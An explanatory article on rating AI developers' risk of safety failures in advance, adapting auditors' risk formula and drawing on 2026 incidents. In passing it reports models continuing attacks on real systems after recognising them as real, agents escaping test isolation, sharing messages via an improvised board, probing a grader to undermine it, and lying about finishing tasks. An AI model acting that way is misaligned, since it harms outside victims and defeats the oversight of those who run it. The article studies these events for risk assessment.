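# Rating the risk of safety failures at AI developers before any incident occurs

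## What is being rated, and why before anything goes wrong?

A safety rating of an AI developer is an advance judgement of how likely the company is to have a serious safety failure. The rater may be an outside research group, an insurer, a regulator or a committee of the company's own board, and the result may be a letter grade, a place on a scale or a probability. A safety rating resembles a credit rating, which grades the chance that a borrower who is still paying will default. Credit agencies can check their grades against thousands of past defaults, but raters of AI developers have no comparable record, which causes much of the difficulty in rating them.

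A developer here means a whole company that trains and runs advanced general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, which excludes firms that build products on someone else's model without significantly extending what the model can do. A safety failure is a breakdown in a developer's models, security or decisions that could cause serious harm, whether or not harm follows. An incident is a safety failure that has happened and come to light, so a company can have had several failures and no incidents.

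The whole company is rated because risk arises from the way its models, computers and management work together. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the organisation. For example, a model that behaves well in every test could still be stolen by someone who gets a contractor's password to the server that holds it.

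### Four kinds of failure

Outsiders can misuse a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One involved a group whose methods resembled those of Midnight Blizzard, a Russia-linked hacking group. According to Anthropic, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the group used AI at nearly every stage of a campaign against Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets, and built a system that rewrote its malware whenever security software flagged it. Any developer with many users will see some misuse, so a rater wants to know how bad it gets before the company notices.

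A model can also do harm that nobody intended. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional companies on a practice network. The network should have been cut off from the internet, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner left it connected. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, broke in, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack. Anthropic judges its incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's aims differ from those its makers intended. That may be right, but the distinction matters less for rating the company than for rating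 the model, since the company was also responsible for the open connection and the thin monitoring of logs.

Theft is the third kind, and here the public evidence is weaker. The main target is a model's weights, which RAND, an American research institute, describes as the learnable parameters that encode its core capabilities. The nearest case of 2026 did not involve stealing weights. In April a group of outsiders gained the use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners for defensive security work. Fortune (2026) reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used details hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup, to guess where the model was. Fortune described the group as still having access, but a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC (2026), includes Anthropic's statement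 that it had revoked that access. A company cannot cut off someone who holds a copy of the weights in this way.

The last kind arises in internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before release. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company never meant to release. An internal team had seen early signs in late May, when a model reached the internet against the rules and used an improvised message board where separate runs were exchanging information. The leaders who handled a related security alert on July 5 did not know about the message board,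 and the tests resumed after repairs. No examination of OpenAI's public products would have found any of this, but an assessor might have found some of it by asking in June how a researcher's odd observation reaches the security team.

Brundage and colleagues add a category that fits none of these well: harms from ordinary use, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Developers' policies cover these harms only in part, and two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not cover them.

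### Ratings and their neighbours

Several other instruments also bear on safety, and people often use the names loosely.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cautions that evaluation results alone cannot express risk, because they measure ability and leave out the other factors that determine whether ability leads to harm.

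In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines whether a company's claims are accurate and whether it meets a stated standard. A company can fully meet a weak standard and still be dangerous, and a good rating should reflect that danger.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer usually writes it to support that conclusion, whereas a rater should have no conclusion to defend.

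A forecast is a probability for a precisely described event by a fixed date, and anyone can score it once the date has passed. A rating given as a probability is also a forecast, but a letter rating is harder to check because no single event can show that a B was wrong.

A rater may draw on all four. For part of this work, auditors have a formula that divides the risk among the company's circumstances, its controls and the auditor's own checks. Several public indexes simply grade the safeguards that developers disclose.

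### Why the incident record cannot do the job

The obvious alternative is to count past failures. If a developer has run for years without a serious one, that is some evidence about next year, but it is weaker evidence than most people expect, and a short calculation shows how much weaker.

Suppose that no developer has yet had a failure of the gravest sort, and that the record amounts to 40 developer-years (ten companies over four years, say). Let p be the chance that a developer has such a failure in a given year. If the years are independent and p is the same throughout, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^40. A clean record is therefore likely when p is tiny and unlikely when p is large. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only one time in twenty:

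(1 − p)^40 = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives 40 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/40, or 7.5% a year (7.2% without the approximation). Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n trials with no failure, the upper bound on the rate is roughly 3/n.

The 7.5% figure is an upper bound, and the true rate may be far lower, but the record alone cannot rule out 7.5%. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. If each had an independent 7.5% risk of a grave failure within a year, the chance of at least one such failure among them that year would be about 61%. Lowering the upper bound to 1% would take 300 developer-years without a grave failure, which 12 companies would need 25 years to accumulate.

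Even this calculation makes the record look more informative than it is, because each of its assumptions is doubtful. The failure rate is hardly constant when the models change every few months. Brundage and colleagues think an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment. A year without incidents on an older, weaker model is even poorer evidence about its successor. Developers also differ in risk, and a rating is meant to tell them apart, but a pooled upper limit is the same for careful and careless companies.

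The calculation also holds only if every failure comes to light. Anthropic's earliest break-ins happened in April 2026, but the company found them only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. Six of those runs, about one in 23,500, had reached real organisations. The two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. Without that review, the public record would still show no failures in April. If only half of all grave failures surfaced, the ceiling after 40 developer-years with no known failures would double to about 15%.

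Public databases do not close the gap. Ziosi and colleagues note that the main ones, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, depend on voluntary participation and are not compatible with one another. They also mix very different things. Brundage and colleagues reviewed the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database and had to exclude some about self-driving cars and others too minor to matter, such as invented citations in a book. The OECD's monitor also has to classify each event as an incident or a hazard from press accounts. Its page on the Claude cases, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), includes a machine-written explanation of the label.

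Voluntary incident records are incomplete, but a worse problem is that a developer adds to its own count by searching its logs and publishing what it finds. Ranking companies by incident count would therefore favor developers that never search.

Waiting for an incident before rating developers is also risky. Many industries came under serious outside oversight only after people had died. Brundage and colleagues give the example of American drug regulation, where approval before sale became compulsory after a medicine, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation is a partial exception, since industry leaders pressed for the federal law of 1926, though much stricter standards followed the Grand Canyon collision of 1956. Those disasters were terrible but limited in scale, and the industries survived to learn from them. If a model helped someone release an engineered pathogen,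 there would be no such chance to learn.

The case for advance ratings is stronger if it addresses the risks of acting early. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too soon, or leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Ratings can be criticised on the same grounds. Ziosi and colleagues observe that where past cases are lacking, risk analysts may have to rely on expert judgement, whose limits for advanced AI remain underexplored. An official-looking grade based on guesswork could do harm by reassuring people.

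The better reply to this comes from engineering. Nuclear analysts assess the risk of a meltdown before one happens by tracing it back to the smaller faults that would have to combine to produce it, and studying those. Less serious incidents are useful in this kind of analysis because a near miss shows which safeguard failed. The events of mid-2026, for example, are valuable evidence about two companies' testing arrangements. Ziosi and colleagues regard such modelling for AI as still in its infancy, but it at least covers causes, which a count of incidents leaves out.

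### Who would use a rating

A board of directors has the most direct use for a rating, because it can delay a release, pay for better security or stop a line of research. OpenAI delayed some of its most advanced training runs in 2026, but after the intrusion. A rating would give directors grounds to do so earlier, if they saw the confidential details. Brundage and colleagues propose sending boards the full report and publishing a shortened version.

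Regulators would use ratings to decide which developers to inspect and, in extreme cases, which to stop. At present, they mostly act after an incident. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the European Commission plans formal proceedings over the summer's break-ins, which could count as a failure of risk assessment. Fines under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of yearly sales. In the US Congress, the Frontier Act would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls*. Officials could hardly use that power without judging the risk in advance.

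Insurers need to put a price on AI-related harm, and some currently exclude such harm from their policies because they cannot estimate it. Brundage and colleagues expect that independent assessment would let insurers offer better terms to companies that submit to it. Investors have a similar interest, though one company's disaster can also lower its rivals' value, as the Three Mile Island accident set back the whole nuclear industry. Several of the paper's many co-authors have a stake in the proposal because they work for organisations that would sell such assessments or insure against such risks, but the argument does not depend on them.

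Customers and the wider public have the least access to information about developers and bear much of the risk. A hospital or ministry choosing between suppliers cannot inspect any of them, and without a credible rating, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one without paying for safeguards. A ranking would be enough for such a buyer, but an insurer needs a probability and the size of the likely loss, and a regulator who intends to halt a training run needs a threshold that would stand up in court.

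## How do auditors divide the risk of a missed error?

Financial auditors cannot check a company's accounts in full. They examine a sample of its transactions, look at how it catches its own mistakes, and then publish an opinion that investors and lenders rely on. The chance that an auditor approves accounts containing a serious error is called audit risk. Since the 1980s, the profession's rules have divided this risk into three parts: how prone the accounts are to error, how often the company's own checks let an error through, and how often the auditor then misses it too. Anyone who assesses an AI developer from outside faces much the same three questions.

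### Three definitions and a product

The division entered the American rules with *Audit risk and materiality in conducting an audit* (1983), usually called SAS 47, from the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator created in 2002, kept an amended version as *Audit Risk and Materiality in Conducting an Audit* and later replaced it with its own *AS 1101* (2010). Outside the United States, the usual text is International Standard on Auditing 200 (ISA 200). The Hong Kong Institute of Certified Public Accountants (HKICPA) publishes a local edition, *Overall Objectives of the Independent Auditor and the Conduct of an Audit* (2009).

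The definitions are nearly the same in these texts. Each applies to a single assertion, meaning a claim in the accounts, such as that the stock listed in the warehouse exists.

Inherent risk is how susceptible an assertion is to a material misstatement "before consideration of any related controls". A misstatement is a gap between what the company reported and what the accounting rules require, whether from error or fraud. It is material if it could reasonably change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. The PCAOB's text of SAS 47 illustrates inherent risk with cash, which is easier to steal than coal.

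Control risk is the risk that the company's controls fail to prevent such a misstatement or detect it in time. The international wording is slightly stricter, because controls must also correct the errors they detect.

Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss a misstatement that exists and could be material.

Audit risk is the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts. It excludes the risk that an auditor wrongly rejects sound accounts, which the HKICPA calls "ordinarily insignificant". An auditor who suspects an error that isn't there will usually do more work and find that the accounts are fine.

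Written as a formula, with initials for the four terms, the model is:

AR = IR × CR × DR

AS 1101 describes audit risk only as "a function of" the risk of misstatement and detection risk, not as their product. The HKICPA notes that some auditors find a mathematical model useful, but it regards risk assessment as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement. The formula that multiplies the risks comes from an appendix to an older standard on sampling. According to *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk* (Leslie, 1984), the earlier version left out inherent risk, in effect setting it at 1, because it was considered difficult and costly to quantify. SAS 47 then made it a full factor.

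### Choosing how much to test

Inherent risk and control risk belong to the company and would be the same without an audit, so the auditor can only assess them. Detection risk depends on the auditor, who can lower it by testing more items, using better tests or testing closer to the end of the year. In practice, auditors therefore decide how much audit risk they will accept, estimate the two company risks, and use the formula to work out how low detection risk must be.

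Suppose that the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. The accounts are complicated, so inherent risk is 0.8, and the company's controls catch about half of the errors that arise, so control risk is 0.5. Then:

DR = 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125

The auditor must plan tests that would miss an existing material error no more than one time in eight.

The number of checks an auditor needs depends on how common the faults are. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the arithmetic for random checks on pieces of AI research. If a quarter of the pieces are faulty, 17 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one faulty piece. The chance that n checks all miss is 0.75 to the power n, so eight checks bring it below one in eight. If only 1% of the pieces are faulty, getting below one in eight takes 207 checks, and the auditor will do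 better to check pieces that seem suspicious. These figures assume that checking a faulty piece always exposes the fault.

Auditors may be tempted to underestimate a company's risks because a low estimate saves them work. To counter this, the rules give auditors no credit for controls they have not tested. According to Accounting Today's *AICPA publishes audit risk guide*, a newer AICPA standard, SAS 145, requires auditors to set control risk at its maximum in that case. In the example, this would raise control risk from 0.5 to 1 and lower the acceptable detection risk from 0.125 to 0.0625.

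Auditors also may not skip testing altogether. If an auditor put inherent risk at 0.2 and control risk at 0.25, their product would already be 0.05, and the formula would allow a detection risk of 1, which means no tests at all. The PCAOB's text of SAS 47 forbids auditors to rely on their assessments of the company alone where a material misstatement could exist. Both rules would carry over well to AI developers, because outsiders know about their safeguards mostly from the developers' own descriptions.

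### What a clean opinion is worth

A 5% audit risk means that the auditor approves wrong accounts in 5% of all audits. Those audits include ones in which the auditor finds an error and refuses approval, so the share of approved accounts that are wrong can be higher than 5%.

The difference is easier to see with 1,000 companies like the one in the example, assuming the auditor's tests never raise a false alarm.

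| What happens | Companies | Auditor's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| No material error arises | 200 | Clean, and correct |
| An error arises and the company's controls correct it | 400 | Clean, and correct |
| An error gets past the controls and the auditor finds it | 350 | Not clean |
| An error gets past the controls and the auditor misses it | 50 | Clean, and wrong |

The auditor approves 650 sets of accounts, and 50 of them are wrong. The chance that an approved set of accounts is wrong is therefore 50/650, or 7.7%.

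Statisticians call this a posterior probability, meaning the chance of something after taking the evidence into account. Here it is AR / (AR + 1 − IR × CR). The term IR × CR is the chance that an error remains after the company's controls have done their work. Auditors call it the risk of material misstatement, and it is also known as residual risk. The posterior depends heavily on it, even when the auditor hits the 5% target every time:

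| Residual risk | Detection risk needed for 5% audit risk | Chance that an approved account is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 5.3% |
| 0.40 | 0.125 | 7.7% |
| 0.70 | 0.071 | 14.3% |
| 0.95 | 0.053 | 50% |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 100% |

In the bottom row, an error is certain to remain, so every clean opinion is a mistake, however rarely the auditor gives one. *Audit risk in terms of probabilities* (Johnstone, 1994) argues more generally that the two measures are linked through Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, but are not necessarily correlated.

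Auditors disagreed over which measure to use. *Audit Risk Modelling* (Woodhead, 1992) described a split between the multiplied formula, used in the United States and Britain, and a posterior formula, used in Canada. Leslie favoured the posterior, but his version gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2), or 20%, for the example because its denominator leaves out the 400 companies whose controls caught an error. *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework* (Kinney, 1984) pointed out the omission and gave the more complete version, which gives 7.7%.

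Leslie's figure still applies to the narrower case in which the auditor finds nothing and also learns that the company's own controls caught nothing. Only 250 of the 1,000 companies fit that description, and 50 of them have a hidden error. So a clean internal record should make an assessor more suspicious, at least where there is good reason to expect errors. For example, an AI developer that has never caught its models misbehaving may have poor monitoring.

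Two of the assumptions behind the 7.7% figure make audits look more reliable than they are. The first is that tests never raise false alarms. Real tests do, and some sound companies lose their clean opinions as a result. Kinney's illustration has two stages of testing, with false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%. At those rates, the number of sound companies with clean opinions would fall from 600 to 513, and the chance that an approved account is wrong would rise to 8.9%. The second assumption is that the auditor judges the company's risk correctly, and a mistake there has a larger effect. If control risk in the example were really 0.8 but the auditor tested as though it were 0.5, audit risk would be 8% and the chance that an approved account is wrong would be about 18%.

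### From accounts to an AI developer

For an AI developer, the material misstatement becomes a serious safety failure, and the auditor becomes an outside assessor.

| Risk | In a company's accounts | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent risk | A material error would arise without controls | A serious failure would arise if the developer had no safeguards |
| Control risk | The company's controls fail to prevent or correct it | The developer's safeguards fail to prevent or catch it |
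| Detection risk | The auditor's tests miss it | An outside assessor misses a failure that the safeguards also missed |
| Audit risk | The accounts are wrong and the auditor approves them | A failure remains and the assessor misses it too |

For the theft of a model's weights, inherent risk depends on how much thieves want the model and how capable they are. Control risk depends on who can log in and whether anyone notices a strange login. Detection risk is the chance that an assessor reviewing the company's security overlooks a contractor's account that would let a thief in.

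Auditors judge these risks separately for each assertion, and an assessor should do the same for each kind of failure. Leslie compared a financial institution that holds securities with a firm that makes concrete road supports weighing at least two tons. The securities would disappear quickly if someone left them on a table, but an independent service can price them at once. Nobody will steal the supports, but they are hard to price because their steel comes from a German mill that charges by the kilogram in another currency. Similarly, a developer that keeps its best model inside the company faces little risk from malicious customers, but may face a high risk from its own use of that model.

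Some risks affect every assertion at once. In AS 1101 these include a weak control environment and business pressures that tempt managers to manipulate the accounts. The equivalent at an AI developer is pressure to release a model before a rival does, which can weaken testing, security and management together. Multiplying the three risks assumes they are independent, and such pressure is one reason to doubt that. Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 2* (2000) reports that researchers and practitioners have criticized the same assumption in ordinary auditing.

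A control can fail because it is badly designed or because people do not carry out a good design, and both kinds of control risk apply directly to AI developers. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, expect auditors at these companies to examine both. Anthropic's practice network had a sound design that called for no internet connection, but in operation it had one, so an assessor who read only the plans would have marked it as safe.

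Other parts of the model are harder to apply. Audit risk is the risk that an auditor gives a wrong opinion, so it requires an opinion. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) models its audits of algorithms on financial audits and requires each to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, whereas a risk assessment can end in an open list of concerns. A letter grade falls between the two. A rater who gives a developer a C+ has neither approved nor rejected it, so audit risk has no meaning until the rater says which grades count as approval.

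A bigger difficulty is that a safety rating covers the coming year, while accounts cover a year that has ended. Every error in the accounts already exists when the auditor arrives, but a safety assessor can find only weaknesses that exist today. Suppose half of next year's failures will come from models or systems that the developer has not yet built. An assessor who misses one existing weakness in eight would then miss 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.125 of all failures, or 56%. With a residual risk of 0.4, audit risk would be 22.5% instead of 5%. Auditors recognise a version of this problem. The HKICPA lists future events that could put a company out of business among the matters for which the limits of an audit are particularly significant.

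### Finding a problem and fixing it

The most common misuse of the formula would be to treat audit risk as the chance that the developer fails. In the worked example, that would mean reporting a 5% chance of failure for a company whose own safeguards leave a failure in place 40% of the time.

The gap between the two figures is the assessor's contribution, and it reduces danger only if someone acts on what the assessor finds. Out of 1,000 developers with these numbers, 400 have a failure that their safeguards missed, and the assessor finds 350 of them. If all 350 developers fix the problem, 50 failures remain, and the chance of failure does fall to 5%. If half of them fix it, 225 remain, or 22.5%. If none do, all 400 remain. With f as the share of findings that lead to a fix, the chance that a failure remains is:

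IR × CR × (1 − f × (1 − DR))

This equals audit risk only when f is 1. When f is 0, it equals residual risk, regardless of the assessor's quality.

Even if nobody fixes anything, outsiders can still use the assessment to identify the riskier developers. The chance of a remaining failure is 7.7% among the 650 developers with a clean result and 100% among the other 350. But the average over all 1,000 is still 40%, the same as before the assessment.

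The distinction seldom causes trouble in financial auditing, because the rules attach a consequence to a finding. Under the PCAOB's text of SAS 47, an auditor who concludes that accounts are materially misstated should ask management to correct them and, if management refuses, issue a qualified or adverse opinion, which warns every reader. The warning alone can prevent the loss, since wrong accounts do much of their harm by misleading people into bad decisions. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) builds this into a mathematical model of auditing, in which a firm is about to invest in a project that may be worthless. If the auditor discovers that it is, the firm does not invest, and nobody loses the money.

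A published warning about an AI developer helps customers, who can go elsewhere, and insurers, who can refuse cover. It does less for the people a serious failure would hurt, who may never have dealt with the company. If thieves can reach a model's weights, a bad rating will not keep them out and might even attract them. The developer has to fix the weakness, or someone with authority over the developer has to require it.

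Proposals for auditing AI developers allow for repairs. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work closely with the company, which could fix problems before the results come out. Gomez and colleagues want each finding to have a named owner and a deadline, and want auditors to see evidence before they close it. In their sample entry, a company's routine data deletion has destroyed logs that investigators needed after an incident. Early repair is good for safety, but it can make the published result less informative. A reader who sees only a clean final report cannot tell whether the assessor found no problems or found twenty that the company then hurriedly fixed, and a company that needed twenty fixes probably has worse safeguards. An assessor should therefore report the repairs as well as the result.

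An assessor can lower the risk without finding anything, because developers may take more care if they expect an inspection. Kinney used the example of gun checks at Kansas City airport, where passengers' behaviour depends on the checks they expect. This effect lowers inherent or control risk, so it belongs in the estimate of residual risk. Crediting it to detection as well would count it twice.

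A rating of how likely a developer is to fail should therefore report residual risk, adjusted for what an assessor found and what the developer then fixed. Audit risk instead indicates how far to trust the assessor.

### Training and monitoring

Safety training, in which a developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and behave as intended, is hard to place in the formula because it changes the model itself. One could argue that it is part of inherent risk because a well-trained model is less dangerous by nature, or that it is a control because the company applies it as a safeguard.

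Leslie separated preventive controls, which stop errors from arising, from detective controls, which catch them afterwards. He argued that auditors should consider preventive controls together with inherent risk, which supports putting safety training in inherent risk, since it is preventive. Kinney replied that the two kinds are hard to separate in practice, since an airport X-ray machine finds guns and also discourages people from bringing them.

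Raters can treat training as a control or as part of the model's nature without changing the residual risk, provided that they count it only once. Suppose that an untrained model would cause a serious failure with probability 0.8, that training halves this, and that monitoring catches half of what is left. If training is a control, inherent risk is 0.8 and control risk is 0.25. If it is part of the model's nature, inherent risk is 0.4 and control risk is 0.5. The residual risk is 0.2 either way. But a rater could measure the trained model, record an inherent risk of 0.4, and then count the training again by setting control risk at 0.25, which would give a residual risk of 0.1, half the true figure. Kinney feared that auditors would make this kind of mistake when SAS 47 added inherent risk to a formula in which many of them had already allowed for it.

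It is better to treat training as a control, because the definition of inherent risk excludes everything the company does to reduce the danger, including training. Training can also fail like other controls. Gomez and colleagues note that refusals and classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, fail at measurable rates, and that confidence in them decays as attackers find new methods. A rater who counts training as part of inherent risk can easily forget to ask whether anyone has tested it. In principle, an assessor can test it separately by comparing the finished model with versions saved earlier in training. Brundage and colleagues include access to multiple versions even at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

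The developer's own monitoring is a control, because detection risk covers only the outside assessor's procedures. Under the international definition of control risk, the company must detect the problem and correct it in good time. The control failed at both Anthropic and OpenAI, even though each company detected something. Anthropic did not find its April break-ins until July, and word of OpenAI's message board never reached the leaders who needed it.

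Some developers pay specialist organisations to test a model before release, and these tests are harder to classify. If only the company gets the results and uses them to fix the model, the testing works as a control. If the tester publishes a verdict for others to rely on, the testing is closer to an audit. A single test may serve both purposes, and the rater then has to count it only once, as one or the other.

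Records of what monitoring has caught need similar care. Leslie suggested looking for evidence that controls had stopped errors. Kinney warned that where discipline is poor, employees may record catches that never happened or count things that weren't errors. A developer's count of blocked attacks may be unreliable for the same reasons, so an assessor should examine a sample of the blocked cases before trusting the total.

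### What counts as serious

The formula is meaningless without a threshold for how large an error must be to count. A large set of accounts almost certainly contains some trivial error. According to the PCAOB's text of SAS 47, the risk of an extremely small misstatement may be very high while the risk of an extremely large one is very low. The same holds for misuse of a popular model, so a 40% risk rating is useful only if the rater specifies how serious the misuse would have to be.

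Auditors treat an error as material if it would change the decision of a reasonable person reading the financial statements. Where this gives several thresholds, they plan for the smallest. If a $100,000 error would matter to reported profit but it would take a $200,000 error to matter to the balance sheet, the auditor looks for errors of $100,000 or more.

The closest thing developers have to a materiality threshold is a risk appetite statement, in which a company sets limits on the danger it will accept. Examples from Gomez and colleagues include zero tolerance for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a defined limit on how much a model may add to an attacker's abilities in cyberspace. Auditors can check whether the company's release decisions breach these limits. This is a good test of whether a developer keeps its commitments, but a poor basis for comparing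 developers, because a company could improve its rating by tolerating more risk. Auditors set materiality according to what matters to the people who rely on the accounts. An equivalent threshold for AI would reflect what matters to the people who would bear the harm, and a rater would have to set it, since no developer can be neutral about it.

A second problem is that safety failures, unlike accounting errors, have no agreed common unit such as money, so there is no agreed way to add a hundred small data leaks to one case of help with a pathogen. The practical solution is to set a separate threshold for each kind of failure in its own terms, such as the theft of a complete copy of a model's weights.

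Small events can matter for what they reveal. Under SAS 47, as adopted by the PCAOB, a minor illegal payment may be material if it could lead to a large liability. By the same reasoning, an improvised message board that did no damage in May deserved more weight than its immediate effects suggested.

### How much of the formula anyone has used

No published rating of an AI developer appears to assign a number, or even a grade, to each of the three risks and combine them. Gomez and colleagues come closest. They propose that internal auditors spend their time on the areas with the highest residual risk, judged from inherent risk and the effectiveness of controls. Their sample register gives illustrative scores of 15 for the theft of weights by a state and 8 for the internal misuse of an unreleased model, but their scheme has no separate term for the chance that the auditor misses something.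 Brundage and colleagues describe what an assessor could miss at each level of assurance, but don't assign probabilities.

Splitting residual risk into inherent risk and control risk may not be the best way to estimate it. Kinney preferred to judge the two together. In his airport example, a guard can make a reasonable guess at how many planes leave with a gun on board, but not at how many passengers would carry guns if there were no checks, because nobody has ever seen the airport run without them. The international standards, however, now require auditors to assess inherent risk separately.

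Unlike the guard, AI assessors can test what a model does without its filters, because the developer can switch them off. This works for one model and one set of filters, but nobody can switch off a company's security team, managers and habits to see how often it would fail without them.

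## What makes a developer risky before its safeguards are counted?

A rater can't observe a developer operating without its safeguards, so it has to estimate inherent risk from the factors that drive it. These are what the models can do, whether they tend to misbehave, how widely people use them and with what permissions, how fast they improve, and how much commercial pressure the company is under. Outsiders can observe all of these to some degree, but the evidence on what models can do is much better than the evidence on commercial pressure.

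### What the models can do

A model's capability limits the harm it can do. A model that cannot find a software flaw cannot break into another company, whatever its aims or those of its users. Capability is also the driver of risk with the most public data. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, measures models by how long a human programmer would need to do the software tasks the models can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports times of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

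The 12-hour figure is uncertain. METR's range is 5 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few that it failed. Broad bands suit data like this better than exact scores. Shanghai AI Lab (2025) sorts models into coloured risk zones and put most of them in the middle (yellow) zone for persuasion and manipulation. It could not rule out that most models also belonged there for biological and chemical risks. A cautious rater would put those models in yellow too, since nobody has shown that they lack the ability.

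Skill at programming bears on break-ins but is weak evidence about skill in virology, so the two need separate scores.

### Whether they tend to misbehave

A rater can look at how often models misbehave in tests and at what they have done in real use. Test results depend heavily on how hard the task is. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for its predecessor and 10% for the model before that. Models cheat far less on ordinary tasks. Two developers' figures are therefore comparable only if the tasks were equally hard, and developers mostly choose their own tasks at present. The jump from 7% to 29% is also a reason not to use one model's score to rate its successor.

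METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) defines the two scales METR uses for real incidents. Overreach is how far an agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) knowingly went beyond what its user intended. Deceptiveness covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide evidence. A rater could place each of a developer's incidents on both scales. The number of incidents is useful only alongside the number of runs the developer searched.

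Minor cheating deserves some weight in the score, because the same goal can lead to serious harm. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Platformer, writes that most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were seeking information about the automated scorer that would grade their work, to find better ways to undermine it. That is roughly the same reason other models fake test results.

### How much people use them, and with what access

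The number of users matters most for misuse. If one user in a million wants help with an attack, a developer with 500 million users has 500 such people, and a developer with two million has two.

A rater would ask how many agents a developer runs internally, how long it runs them before release, and what they can reach. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The amount of activity also matters. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators that agents work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). In the Hugging Face attack, agents took about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, an average of nearly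 five a minute, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Permissions are harder to classify, because restricting them is a safeguard. One solution is to score the access that an agent's work requires. An agent that only summarises documents needs to read files, one that runs experiments needs to start jobs on the company's computers, and one that helps build the next model may need to change the systems that train it. These three jobs could form a scale. Any access beyond what the job requires is a weakness in the developer's controls.

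### How fast the models improve

A rating must also allow for models that do not exist yet, so it matters how quickly a developer's models improve. Suppose a developer without safeguards would have a 1% chance of a serious failure this month. Its risk over a year would be 1 − 0.99^12, or 11%, if that monthly chance stayed the same, and 22% if it doubled every six months. Nobody has measured how risk grows with capability, so these numbers only illustrate how far off a rater could be by scoring just today's models.

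Capability growth itself is easier to observe. The rise from three hours to 12 hours between August 2025 and February 2026 is two doublings, or one every three months. The doubling time would be about eight months at the bottom of METR's range for Opus 4.6 and about six weeks at the top. A rater could score this driver as a doubling time if the score includes the range. The pace also differs between companies and over time. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

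### Commercial pressure

The evidence on this question is mostly testimony, with little data. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as racing each other towards AI that is better than the best humans at everything. Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and resigned partly after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also resigned, and *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (thezvi) quotes Robinson's view that the companies are not being nearly careful enough. Both know OpenAI from the inside, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of its staff.

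The companies' own behaviour is also evidence of competitive pressure. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown by all the leading developers, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea. Executives who want everyone to slow down together probably feel unable to do so alone. But companies can resist this pressure to some extent, since Anthropic temporarily paused some training, according to Fortune.

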